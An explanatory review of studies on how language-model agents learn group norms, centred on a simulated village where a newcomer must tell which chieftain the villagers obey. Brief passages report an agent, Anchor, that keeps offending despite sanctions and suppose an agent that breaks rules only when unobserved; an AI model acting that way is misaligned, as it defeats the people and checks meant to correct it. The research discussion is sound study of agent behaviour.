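# How generative agents learn social norms from a community or an authority, and how their normative competence is measured

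## What it means to learn a norm from a community or from an authority

Generative agents are computer programs that decide what to do and say by querying a large language model, usually with added memory and planning. Researchers use them to populate simulated villages and markets, and developers are building them to trade, drive and work among people. Any group that an agent joins will have norms. These are shared classifications of behaviour as acceptable or not, which the group upholds through its responses to violations. A newcomer can learn these norms by watching what members do and what they punish, or from someone who announces the rules. Since 2024, a small number of experimental studies have tested which of these sources generative agents follow and how well they interpret them.

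A community and an authority can disagree about a norm. Suppose a newcomer arrives in a farming village where the chief tells everyone to pick apples, but the villagers all pick bananas and complain when the newcomer picks apples. Most people would conclude that the norm is to pick bananas and that the chief has no real authority. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) simulates a similar village, with named chieftains, to test whether an agent running on a language model would conclude the same.

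The vocabulary for such experiments comes mostly from an economic theory of law by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist. Hadfield also co-authored several of the main experimental papers, so the theory and its tests share assumptions.

### Norms as shared classifications

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) asks how a group could keep order without police or naturally public-spirited members. Its account starts from punishment. If people can predict that an act will be punished, they will mostly avoid it, so compliance is fairly easy to explain. It is harder to explain why anyone takes the trouble to punish, and why different people punish the same acts.

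In this literature, a sanction is any disadvantage a violator suffers because of the violation, such as mockery, silence, refusal to trade or exclusion. Third-party punishment is a sanction from someone the violation did not harm. For example, a trader who stops dealing with someone who cheated him is retaliating, but a neighbour who also stops dealing with the cheat, and loses business as a result, is carrying out third-party punishment.

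Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in a draft of *What is Law?*, model two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer pays a price P, honest delivery costs the seller c, and the seller values next period's money at a fraction δ of today's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller c. If only that buyer stops buying for a period, the seller loses δ(P − c); if both do, the seller loses 2δ(P − c). Only a joint boycott therefore deters cheating when c lies between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ). With a price of 100 and δ at 0.9, that range runs from about 47 to about 64. If c is 55, a lone boycott costs the seller 40.5, which is less than cheating saves, while a joint boycott costs 81.

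So the buyers need each other, but each judges the seller by private standards that the other cannot see. A late delivery may ruin one and barely inconvenience the other. They need a public label, "wrongful" or "not wrongful", that both will consult before deciding whether to boycott. A classification institution is anything that supplies this label. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) takes the term from machine learning, where a classifier sorts items into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail.

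A shared label is still not enough to sustain a boycott, because boycotting is costly and the seller may have treated one of the buyers well. In the model, that buyer joins in anyway, because if it stayed out, everyone would conclude that the scheme had collapsed and the buyer would lose its future protection. This only works if the public labels agree with the buyer's private judgement often enough to make the protection worth having. When these conditions hold, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. On this view, a norm consists of a pattern of conduct and expected punishment, whether or not anyone has written it down.

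The 2012 result shows that order without central enforcement is possible among three calculating agents, but it does not explain how a group comes to pick one classification institution over its rivals. The experiments with generative agents do not explain this either, because they start after the group has chosen and test whether an outsider can tell which institution it chose.

### Unwritten understanding and identifiable bodies

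A classification institution need not be a person or a building. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, allow for one that is entirely implicit. In such a group an outsider can discover the classification only by observation: which acts do people choose freely without trouble, and which tempting acts do they avoid, or suffer for? The outsider can also ask members what they think people may do. The essay's name for an order of this kind is simply culture. (Hadfield and Weingast's 2014 article uses "classification institution" more narrowly, for an identifiable body.)

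Small hunter-gatherer bands probably worked this way for most of human history, though the evidence comes from the few foraging societies that survived long enough for anthropologists to visit. Members classify and punish behaviour at the same time, by discussing it and mocking it. As a group grows, trade and the division of labour bring in people with different backgrounds and new kinds of conduct, which expose gaps and conflicts in the old understandings. The group then has a use for an identifiable body that can settle what counts as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include village elders, rabbinical teachings and the United States Supreme Court. In medieval Iceland, a Law Speaker could declare what the law was, while ordinary people enforced it.

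A group needs an identifiable body to judge acts when its members disagree about them. Size matters only because larger groups tend to disagree more, so a thousand people who all judged alike would not need one. Such a body can also change the rules deliberately. A legislature can require seat belts from next year, whereas unwritten custom changes gradually. For the body to be useful, members must be able to find out what it has decided and trust that its classifications will be reasonably clear and stable. Otherwise they can't count on one another to punish the same acts.

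### Where authority comes from

In this account, an institution such as the chief has authority only because members act on what it says and punish those who don't. If the chief calls for apples and nobody picks them or minds when others don't, his call changes nothing. Modern states depend on the same thing less directly, since a court order has no effect if officials ignore it and the public lets them. Sarkar and colleagues use "authoritative" for the institution that a group follows and enforces in this way.

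Learning from a community and learning from an authority therefore overlap. A newcomer who obeys a real authority is also conforming to the community, because the community's behaviour is what makes the authority real. Much of the question is how a newcomer can tell which chief has authority. A chief's announcement is very weak evidence, since an ignored chief can sound as confident as an obeyed one. Members' behaviour is better evidence, but it can mislead. If everyone picks bananas and nobody minds when a newcomer picks apples, there may be no norm about fruit. If villagers quietly pick bananas but scold anyone they catch doing it, quoting the chief, then the chief has some authority even though the villagers break the rule themselves.

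The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes expecting that others will do something from expecting that they will disapprove of anyone who does not. Most commuters carry umbrellas on a wet morning, for example, but nobody scolds those who don't. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarises her view that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow it, approve of it, or both. Watching the banana-pickers supports an expectation about what they will do, but only their complaints, or their answers when asked, support an expectation about what they will disapprove of.

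In many simulated groups, the established members (the background agents) both follow the norm and punish violations, so a newcomer that only copies them will appear to understand the norm. An experiment can distinguish copying from understanding only when the group also displays habits it does not enforce. Adopting those habits along with the norm is called over-imitation, and human children do it too.

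Some experiments use "authority" in the more everyday sense of rank or expertise. They attach a title or credential to a speaker and measure whether the agent defers. A professor whom everybody ignores has authority in this sense but not in Hadfield and Weingast's. A model's deference to titles is weak evidence about whether it can tell which institution a group obeys, and a strong habit of deference might even make it worse at this.

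### Competence, compliance and prior knowledge

Researchers define normative competence in two ways. Sarkar and colleagues (2024) define it as the capacity to recognise and reason about the norms and institutions that shape a group's behaviour, together with the "capacity and incentive" to punish violations and to respond to punishment. Hadfield and colleagues (2026) define it as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. An experimenter can test each of these steps separately. Only the 2024 definition mentions institutions and includes a motive, whereas Hadfield and colleagues treat the motive to uphold norms largely as a separate matter.

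*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) shows why the motive matters. In one study of its simulated society, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Anchor's profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Anchor could interpret the sanction but had no incentive to respond, so it is not competent by the 2024 definition. By the 2026 definition, its competence depends on whether "ability to adjust" means that the agent could adjust or that it does, and the study does not settle whether Anchor would have behaved better under another profile.

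Normative compliance is acting as the norm requires, whether or not the agent understands it. Hadfield and colleagues define it a little more strictly, as voluntary adherence even where a violation would probably go unpunished, and they propose measuring it separately from normative competence. An agent is competent to within a margin ε if, across a range of possible communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that already knows each community's norms and sanctions. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, ε cannot be zero. They measure compliance by sanction regret, which is the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those that would occur in the group's equilibrium, with later acts given less weight. An agent that breaks the rules only when nobody is looking can be highly competent and still have high sanction regret, while an agent that blindly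 copies others may have low sanction regret without understanding the norms.

Both definitions require more than obedience. Membership includes punishing others, and punishment has its own norms, sometimes called metanorms, which vary considerably between societies. The human study *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people learn general rules of enforcement by watching others punish. So far, the main tests of generative agents score only the newcomer's own behavior, not whether it would punish the right people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses the term "normatively competent agents" more loosely and sets a higher standard, under which agents grasp the deeper functions of norms and adapt them to new situations.

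Competence also differs from knowing a lot of norms. Language models have read so much about queueing and table manners that they can answer questions about either without learning anything from the people they are interacting with. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks because they mostly test whether a model recognises or applies conventions it could have met in training. It also includes a condition that gives the model the hidden norm, which separates failures to follow a norm from failures to discover it.

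Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, add that people who sanction someone in real life seldom say which rule was broken. They go quiet, or stop inviting the offender. The paper argues that stating the norm explicitly would reduce the task to following instructions. This is true when the agent has every reason to trust the source of the norm, but less obviously true in the village with the chief, where the agent can easily understand the instruction but has to work out whether anybody else takes it seriously.

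### Arbitrary norms and the agents that came before language models

Experimenters often use arbitrary norms to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. A group enforces these norms, which some papers call "silly rules", even though their content has no practical purpose. Real societies have similar norms. Many cultures have treated using the left hand as rude or unclean, and most have rules about greetings and dress that people enforce in earnest.

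Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied what silly rules might be good for in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (the 2022 published version has "spurious normativity" in its title instead). Their agents were neural networks without a language model, which learned by trial and error in groups of eight, collecting berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous. An agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later, and this delay made the cause hard to learn. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry also marked the eater in a colour that only the others could see. Agents could punish one another by zapping. The punisher lost 20 points if its target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked. Groups with this taboo did better than groups without it, and groups with a second taboo, on a harmless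 berry, did better still. Köster and colleagues explain this by arguing that punishing is a general skill while complying is specific to each rule, so the pointless taboo gave agents extra practice at enforcement, and better enforcement taught everyone to avoid the poison. The experimenters fixed the taboos and rewarded the punishers, so the result doesn't show how a group settles on a norm or why anyone would enforce it without a reward.

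In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed list. Each agent trained its own classifier on a public record of who had punished whom and in what circumstances. It then earned a small internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicted the group would, and a penalty twice as large for punishing against that prediction. In one game, everyone gained if the group planted a single colour of berry, but half the agents preferred red and half green. Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. But early accidents compounded, and some groups settled on blue, which was no agent's favourite. An agent that learns from a community's sanctions learns which behaviour the community punishes, and that behaviour may not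 be harmful to the community or even unwanted by its members.

In a second game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, but better than agents with no classifier. Sarkar and colleagues consider this dependence on public sanctions a weakness, because punishment is rare or private in many real groups. An institution that announces its classifications could make up for the missing evidence, if a newcomer can tell whether anyone follows the institution. Sarkar and colleagues therefore put a single newcomer into a group that already has a norm, instead of trying to grow one from nothing.

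## The orchard experiment: a newcomer, its neighbours and rival chieftains

Sarkar and colleagues built a simulated farming village, Skymeadow, where each agent can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. The experimenters tell the agents that the community does better if everyone harvests the same crop. The reason might be that specialising gets the village a better price at market, or that the village rotates its crops. The simulation does not model this benefit, so the agents have to rely on what the experimenters tell them.

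All the villagers except the newcomer are background agents, which follow fixed rules that the experimenters wrote. The newcomer runs on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. On arrival, its only instruction is to "be a good citizen". Elsewhere the paper gives the agent a different goal, maximising rewards. An agent whose only goal is to maximise rewards needs some reason to respond to criticism. The phrase "good citizen" provides one, but it is ambiguous. It could mean fitting in with the neighbours or obeying the village's leaders, and in one of the two experiments these require opposite behaviour.

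The leaders are named chieftains, who serve as classification institutions. At the start of each step, every chieftain announces which fruit the villagers should harvest. Chieftain Ophilia, for example, urges the "valued citizens of Skymeadow" to pick apples for the community's prosperity. The agents then talk before each picks a fruit. In a sample transcript, one step takes half an hour of village time and includes a single round of conversation.

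Villagers sanction each other through spoken criticism. One tells another that people in this community should be harvesting berries, not apples. Another expresses disappointment at a neighbour's "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance". These remarks state the rule and sometimes name the chieftain behind it, which makes them much more explicit than the silences and missing invitations that Wynn and colleagues had in mind. A newcomer that hears one therefore has less to work out than most human newcomers do.

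Some of the criticism is less helpful. In the sample transcript, Ophilia calls for apples at 8:00 and all four villagers pick bananas. At 8:30 a villager, John, complains that everyone is rushing to harvest apples, though nobody has picked any. Later in the morning Anthony does pick apples. In the next round the others complain that "many" are still following Ophilia's orders, but they don't mention Anthony, who agrees with them and then picks apples again. A newcomer could learn from this conversation that the villagers disapprove of picking apples, but it would struggle to connect any complaint with a particular act.

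### An ignored chieftain and several rivals

Sarkar and colleagues ran two experiments in the village. In the ignored-chieftain experiment, there is only one chieftain, and the background agents all ignore its announcements. They harvest some other fruit and criticise anyone who follows the chieftain's advice. To fit in, the newcomer has to ignore the chieftain too. The experimenters varied the number of background agents and the number of kinds of fruit.

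"Ignored" is a slight understatement here, because these villagers punish a newcomer for obeying the chieftain, whereas villagers who truly ignored the chieftain would not care. The chieftain's announcements are therefore quite informative, since the newcomer should avoid whichever fruit the chieftain names.

In the rival-chieftains experiment, several chieftains make announcements and all the background agents follow the same one. They pick the fruit that this chieftain names and criticise villagers who don't. The newcomer has to find out which chieftain the others obey. The experimenters varied the number of chieftains and, as before, the number of background agents.

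Both experiments compare a newcomer that has the normative module with a baseline newcomer that lacks it. The experimenters start scoring once the newcomer's behaviour has settled, after four to eight steps, and repeat each trial three times. The score is the proportion of the newcomer's harvests that match a chieftain's announcement. A high score is good if the villagers obey that chieftain and bad if they don't.

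### Sanctions as a second game

The paper's formal model begins with what it calls a cooperation dilemma. Take the plan that would give the villagers the largest total payoff if everyone followed it, and call it s*. Villager i faces a dilemma if i could earn more by departing from the plan while everyone else kept to it. If d is the departure and u is i's payoff, this means that

u(d, s*) > u(s*, s*)

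where the first entry in each bracket is what i does and the second is what everyone else does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four farmers earn 0.6 each when they all pick apples. If one switches to plums, which are then scarce, that farmer earns 0.8 and the other three drop to 0.5 each. The farmer who switched gains 0.2, but the village's total falls from 2.4 to 2.3.

Sarkar and colleagues then add a second game, the sanction game, which the same players play alongside the first. A move in this game is not a choice of fruit but a choice of classification: each player adopts a rule that labels conduct as acceptable or punishable. When a player's rule labels a neighbour's conduct as punishable, the player can impose a cost on the neighbour, and the designer of the game decides how large that cost is. If v is the total cost that falls on villager i, then i's payoff becomes

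u' = u − v

The sanctions resolve the dilemma if departing from s* gave a higher payoff without them but gives a lower one with them, so that u'(d, s*) < u'(s*, s*). The gain from departing must therefore be smaller than the extra sanctions it attracts. If each neighbour's criticism lowers the plum picker's payoff by 0.1, three critics reduce it from 0.8 to 0.5, below the 0.6 from picking apples. A single critic reduces it only to 0.7, so plums remain the better choice.

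The word "extra" matters because neighbours may disagree about what to punish. Suppose two of the three criticise plum picking but the third criticises apple picking. A farmer who picks plums now ends up with 0.6 and one who picks apples with 0.5, so the plan fails even though all three neighbours are willing to punish. Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers had the same problem with their dishonest seller.

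As written, the paper's definition is looser than this explanation, because it requires only that sanctions make one tempting departure unprofitable. To keep a farmer picking apples, the sanctions would have to outweigh whatever the farmer could gain from any departure, including switching to peaches.

The simulated village also lacks much of what the model describes. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine the payoffs for complying with norms or enforcing them, and they do not describe any fruit that earns its picker more than the others. The newcomer has to learn what its neighbours expect, but it does not have to resist any temptation to ignore those expectations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would follow a norm that required it to give something up.

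### What a chieftain adds

Once villagers are willing to punish, they can sustain many norms. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that sufficiently patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain any cooperative outcome by punishing whoever departs from it. The theorem also applies to the sanction game, which the villagers play repeatedly. They could settle on criticising everyone who doesn't pick apples, or everyone who doesn't pick bananas, or on a rule that changes with the day of the week. Because there are infinitely many possibilities, the villagers need some way of arriving at the same one. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

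The model's solution is a correlated equilibrium, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. An outside source suggests an action to each player, and nobody can gain by departing from the suggestion as long as the others follow theirs. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with a game known as the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite venue, 1 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they end up apart. They can agree to toss a coin to choose the venue. Each then expects the other to follow the result, so neither gains by going elsewhere, and each gets 1.5 on average.

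A coin doesn't help in another of Aumann's examples, his version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6. Defecting is also better against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting however the coin lands, so no suggestion to cooperate can be part of an equilibrium.

This is why the chieftain in the model coordinates what the villagers criticise, and influences what they harvest only through that criticism. If plums are more rewarding, announcing a preference for apples won't by itself change what they harvest, just as the coin doesn't change what players do in the prisoner's dilemma. Choosing what to criticise is more like choosing a venue, because each villager mainly needs to match the others. The chieftain's announcement gives them a common standard, and their combined criticism then makes plums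 unprofitable.

The formal condition for villagers to follow the chieftain seems to contain a slip. Sarkar and colleagues require the expected value of v to be greater when a villager uses the chieftain's classification than when the villager uses any other. But they earlier subtracted v from the payoff, so the condition, read literally, means that villagers follow the chieftain when doing so lowers their payoff more. It makes sense if v now stands for a gain, or if the inequality points the other way. The paper also doesn't work out what a villager would lose by criticising according to a private standard. This question doesn't arise in the experiments, because a script determines what the background agents criticise.

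The condition doesn't determine which chieftain is authoritative in the rival-chieftains experiment either. If everybody followed the same chieftain, whether Ophilia or a rival, nobody would gain by switching to another. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, so a newcomer can't deduce from the payoffs which one the village has settled on.

*Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) is a companion project with several of the same researchers. It replaced the speaking chieftain with a visible object called an altar, based on the idea that early humans treated sacred places as sources of rules. Its agents learned by trial and error, like those of Köster and colleagues, and the study compared groups with and without an altar. In Skymeadow, by contrast, the background agents have nothing to learn, and the experiment tests only the newcomer.

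### The normative module

Earlier research gave some reason to think that GPT-4 would need help with this. Sarkar and colleagues cite research in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma well but did worse at coordination games such as the battle of the sexes. They also cite research in which models struggled to refine their beliefs from patterns they had observed. With the normative module, the language model does the reading and talking, and a simple algorithm keeps track of the chieftains.

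The module works roughly as follows at each step:

1. The agent observes, in ordinary language, what the chieftains announce, what its neighbours harvest and what they criticise.
2. The language model proposes some candidate actions, such as picking apples or speaking to a neighbour.
3. For a candidate action, the module asks the language model whether the community would criticise it.
4. It then asks whether each chieftain would criticise the same action.
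5. It compares the answers and gives more weight to chieftains whose answers agree with the community's.
6. The agent chooses an action, avoiding those that the chieftain it now treats as authoritative would classify as punishable.

Steps 3 and 4 let the agent learn without breaking any rules, because it can consider what would happen if it picked plums and adjust the weights accordingly. This partly addresses the complaint that Vinitsky and colleagues' agents needed a large public record of sanctions. But the module can only make up for missing evidence if the language model's guesses are good.

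The module can already ask what the community would criticise and act on the answer, but knowing which chieftain the community follows also helps, mainly because announcements change. Suppose the villagers have spent a week criticising everyone who didn't pick apples, and this morning Ophilia calls for plums. An agent will switch to plums at once if it has learned that the villagers follow Ophilia, but not if it has learned only that they want apples. A newcomer that knows whom a group obeys can anticipate rules that nobody has enforced yet. In the sample transcript, however, Ophilia calls for apples at every step, so this advantage would not appear in a village like that.

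### How the module weighs the chieftains

For step 5, Sarkar and colleagues use the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which combines predictions from several sources of unknown quality. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, explains it with a forecaster who has to predict each day whether it will rain. The forecaster has only the predictions of a panel of experts and doesn't know which experts are good. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. Every day the forecaster adds up the weights of the experts who predict rain and of those who predict a dry day, and goes with the larger total. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

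In the orchard, the experts are the chieftains, and the question is whether the neighbours would criticise a given action. A chieftain who calls for apples in effect predicts that the neighbours will criticise any action except apple picking.

Suppose there are three chieftains. Ophilia calls for apples, one rival calls for bananas and another for plums. The villagers follow Ophilia. The newcomer considers picking apples and wants to know whether the neighbours would object. Ophilia's announcement implies that they wouldn't, while both rivals' announcements imply that they would. The rivals outvote Ophilia by 2 to 1, so the newcomer's prediction is wrong. If the algorithm halves the weight of each mistaken chieftain, and the same question comes up twice more, the weights change like this:

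| Times both rivals have been wrong | Ophilia | Banana chieftain | Plum chieftain | Ophilia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 80% |

After one round the vote is tied, and after two rounds Ophilia outvotes both rivals combined. The newcomer's choice of question affects how fast this happens. If the newcomer had asked about bananas, only the banana chieftain would have been wrong, because the plum chieftain's announcement also implies that the neighbours would object to bananas.

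Whether Ophilia's share reaches 80% depends on when the algorithm reduces the weights. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, reduce them only when the combined prediction is wrong. Under that rule, her share would stop growing by the time it reached 67%, because the vote would be right from then on. To reach 80%, the algorithm has to penalise mistaken chieftains in every round, as Blum's version does. Littlestone and Warmuth note that their guarantees hold for both versions. Sarkar and colleagues don't specify which they used.

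The guarantee limits how many mistakes the algorithm can make. If there are N chieftains, and the best of them has been wrong m times, then with halving the number of mistakes M is never more than about

2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

In Blum's proof, the weights add up to N at the start. Whenever the combined prediction is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that portion removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the weight of the best chieftain. So (1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M, and solving for M gives the formula.

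With three chieftains, one of whom is never wrong, the formula gives 3.8, so the newcomer can make at most three mistakes. Doubling the number of chieftains adds only about 2.4 to the limit, which suggests that a newcomer should cope with many rival chieftains fairly easily. The result holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even if the chieftains are not independent of one another.

Halving is only an illustration, though, because Sarkar and colleagues do not give the factor by which their module reduces a weight. The factor could matter in trials where behaviour settles within four to eight steps. If the module multiplied a mistaken chieftain's weight by 0.9 instead of 0.5, Ophilia would have only 41% of the total weight after three rounds and would need seven rounds to outvote the two rivals. A factor of zero would make learning very fast by eliminating a chieftain after one mistake,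 but a single misunderstanding could then permanently remove the right chieftain.

Readers are likely to misunderstand the guarantee, because it assumes that the algorithm learns the correct answer after each prediction, as Blum's forecaster can by looking out of the window. As the paper describes it, the module instead compares GPT-4's prediction of what a chieftain would criticise with its prediction of what the community would criticise. If GPT-4 is wrong about the community, the algorithm will shift weight to the wrong chieftain. The formula therefore limits how often the weighted vote disagrees with GPT-4's predictions about the community, but not how often those predictions are wrong.

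A chieftain can predict a group's behaviour without having authority over it. If a chieftain whom nobody listens to recommended each morning whatever the villagers picked the day before, those recommendations would predict the villagers' criticism very well, and the algorithm would give that chieftain a lot of weight. Likewise, if Ophilia and an ignored rival both call for apples, the algorithm can't distinguish between them. To learn whether the villagers obey Ophilia or just happen to want apples, the newcomer would need to see the announcements change or hear a scolding that mentions Ophilia by name.

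### When there is only one chieftain

The algorithm has a more basic problem in the ignored-chieftain experiment, where there is only one chieftain and so nobody else to transfer weight to. The chieftain's weight may fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/8, but the share stays at 100%, so the "majority" always agrees with the chieftain and the newcomer repeats all of the chieftain's mistakes. The mistake formula does not help either, because with N equal to 1 the logarithm is zero and the limit is 2.41m, where m counts the chieftain's own mistakes.

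The module must therefore rely on something else in this experiment, but *Normative Modules* does not explain what. The module might treat the weight as a measure of trust and ignore any chieftain whose weight falls below some threshold. Or the newcomer might act on the answer to the module's other question, whether the community would criticise the action, in which case the weights would not affect what it does.

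The designers could also have added a rival predictor, the simplest being one that always contradicts the chieftain. This would work well with only apples and bananas to choose from, because the formula allows at most two mistakes if the villagers always punish what the chieftain recommends. It would work less well with more kinds of fruit. Suppose the chieftain recommends apples, but the villagers all pick bananas and criticise everything else. The contrary predictor would correctly predict criticism for picking apples but wrongly predict none for picking plums.

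A better rival would be the villagers' own unwritten understanding, represented by a predictor that assumes they will criticise anyone who picks a fruit that most of them aren't picking. This rival would also fit the theory. Sarkar and colleagues define an institutional environment as one with at least one institution that coordinates sanctions, and a chieftain whom everybody defies doesn't coordinate them. Yet the villagers do criticise the same behaviour, so something else must be coordinating them. In the sample transcript, they keep appealing to the wisdom of "the elders", who never appear.

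The baseline newcomer lacks both the weights and the direct question about what the community would criticise. If the newcomer with the module is better at disregarding the chieftain, the question alone could be the cause, because it prompts GPT-4 to reason about the newcomer's neighbours before choosing an action. A third newcomer, with the question but without the weights, would have separated the effect of the question from that of the weights.

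## What the percentage of compliant actions shows as institutions and neighbours are added

When one chieftain calls for apples but the neighbours reject them, the newcomer with the normative module almost never picks apples if it has five neighbours. With only one neighbour, it wrongly obeys the chieftain, and more often as the number of crops grows. Sarkar and colleagues report that the baseline newcomer keeps picking "a high proportion of apples", even when nobody else picks any and the neighbours criticise it.

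In the rival-chieftains experiment, all the neighbours obey a chieftain who calls for apples. The newcomer with the module picks apples in at least 90% of its harvests, for every number of chieftains and neighbours tested. The baseline newcomer often fails to settle on apples, especially when it has few neighbours to criticise it.

Both newcomers run on GPT-4, so if the gap between them is not due to chance, the module must be causing it. The size of the gap and what the newcomer learned from the module are harder to determine.

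### One neighbour against one chieftain

Sarkar and colleagues call the apple picking in the one-neighbour result an error in their discussion, but reasonable in the caption to the same results, because the village then consists of only the newcomer, the chieftain and one other member. Under Hadfield and Weingast's theory, it is better described as an error, because the neighbour is the only one who punishes anything, and punishes apple picking. In the caption, Sarkar and colleagues treat the chieftain's announcement as a vote that cancels the neighbour's, which gives the chieftain authority that nobody in the village recognises.

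Still, it is fairly sensible for a newcomer to hesitate when one neighbour objects and conform when five do. Suppose one villager in four is an eccentric who objects to whatever the chieftain recommends. A single objection could easily come from an eccentric, but the chance that five objectors are all eccentrics is about one in a thousand, assuming they formed their opinions independently.

This doesn't explain why the newcomer obeys the chieftain more when there are more crops. A newcomer choosing at random would obey less, picking apples half the time with two crops and a fifth of the time with five. Perhaps the announcement matters more when the alternatives are less clear. A complaint about apples leaves only bananas when there are two crops, but it leaves four possibilities when there are five, and apples are the only crop that anyone has publicly recommended. But the newcomer could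 also copy its neighbour, and the experiment doesn't show why it fails to.

Five neighbours give the newcomer five times as many harvests to copy as one does, and probably more criticism too. To separate these effects, the experimenters could have given the newcomer five neighbours of whom only one criticises, or one neighbour who criticises five times as often. The number of neighbours also differs from population size in studies of how conventions form, which is the number of agents learning from one another, because only the newcomer learns in the orchard.

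### How the choice of standard changes the score

The compliance rate is the percentage of an agent's counted actions that a stated standard classifies as acceptable:

compliance rate = 100% × (counted actions that the standard accepts) ÷ (all counted actions)

An experimenter has to choose the standard for compliance and the actions to count. In the orchard, the standard is always a chieftain's announcement, and the counted actions are the newcomer's harvests after its behaviour has settled. Conversation doesn't count, so a newcomer that scolded its neighbours for picking apples and then picked apples itself would get the same score as one that picked them without comment.

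In the sample transcript, the villager Anthony's compliance rate depends heavily on whose standard is applied and which steps are counted. Anthony picks apples in the sixth and seventh of the eight steps and bananas in the rest. The rate is 25% by Chieftain Ophilia's standard, which calls for apples throughout, and 75% by the other villagers' standard. If the count starts at the fifth step, both figures become 50%.

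It isn't clear which standard the transcript is meant to illustrate. Sarkar and colleagues caption it "Following the correct Authoritative Institution", but the villagers criticise Ophilia's orders and pick bananas in 30 of their 32 harvests. The caption may be on the wrong transcript. Or the authoritative institution may be the absent "elders" whom the villagers keep quoting, but the elders supposedly taught them to diversify, which doesn't fit a harvest of almost nothing but bananas. The transcript also doesn't show anyone learning a norm. Alice, the villager marked "Me", warns against apples before anyone else has spoken and picks bananas from the first step onwards.

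In the ignored-chieftain experiment, where a low score is good, a newcomer can score a perfect 0% without fitting in. Suppose there are k crops, the newcomer picks the chieftain's crop in a fraction a of its harvests, and it spreads the rest evenly over the other crops. Its agreement with the neighbours is then

(1 − a) ÷ (k − 1)

With five crops, a newcomer that never picks apples but otherwise chooses at random matches its neighbours only 25% of the time. If it had picked at random from all five, it would have matched them 20% of the time. The gap is much larger when there are fewer crops:

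| Number of crops | Agreement with neighbours when choosing among all crops at random | Agreement when choosing at random but avoiding the chieftain's crop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |

With two crops, avoiding the chieftain's crop is the same as conforming, but with five, a newcomer that avoids apples may have learned only that they attract complaints. Sarkar and colleagues report that apple picking disappears in the larger groups, but not what the newcomer picks instead. The percentage of bananas would have shown whether it conforms. It may well do so, since it can see everyone else picking bananas.

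The rival-chieftains experiment doesn't have this problem, because the authoritative chieftain and the neighbours want the same crop. But it is hard to know what score to expect from guesswork. A newcomer that picks one of five crops at random scores 20%. One that obeys a chieftain chosen at random scores 50% with two chieftains and 33% with three, if each names a different crop. If the authoritative chieftain and a rival both call for apples, a newcomer that obeys the rival still scores 100%.

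According to Sarkar and colleagues, the baseline newcomer does worse with few neighbours and "more restricted options", which is puzzling given these chance levels. If those options are chieftains or crops, the newcomer does worst where a random guess is most likely to be right. It may then systematically prefer something other than apples, or the pattern may be noise.

A newcomer with a 90% chance of complying at each harvest, independently of the other harvests, has only a 35% chance of completing ten without a violation. One violation in ten harvests still scores 90% in the orchard, whereas Li and colleagues fail a whole test episode for a single violation. Which measure is fairer depends on how the group treats violations. A single violation probably matters little if villagers only grumble about it, but it outweighs nine compliant harvests if the group expels people for a first offence.

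### What three runs can establish

Three runs of each condition give only a rough estimate of how often the newcomer settles on the right crop. Suppose the newcomer does so in all three. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability p³, which is about 2.5% when p is 29%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, therefore runs from about 29% to 100%.

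That calculation uses a cautious method called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend two less conservative methods for small samples, and these put the lower limit at about 40% and 44%. All three methods leave open the possibility that the newcomer would fail half the time. The formula that most researchers use for error bars is no help here. It estimates the standard error of a success rate p from n trials as

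√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which is zero when every trial succeeds. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, this wrongly suggests certainty.

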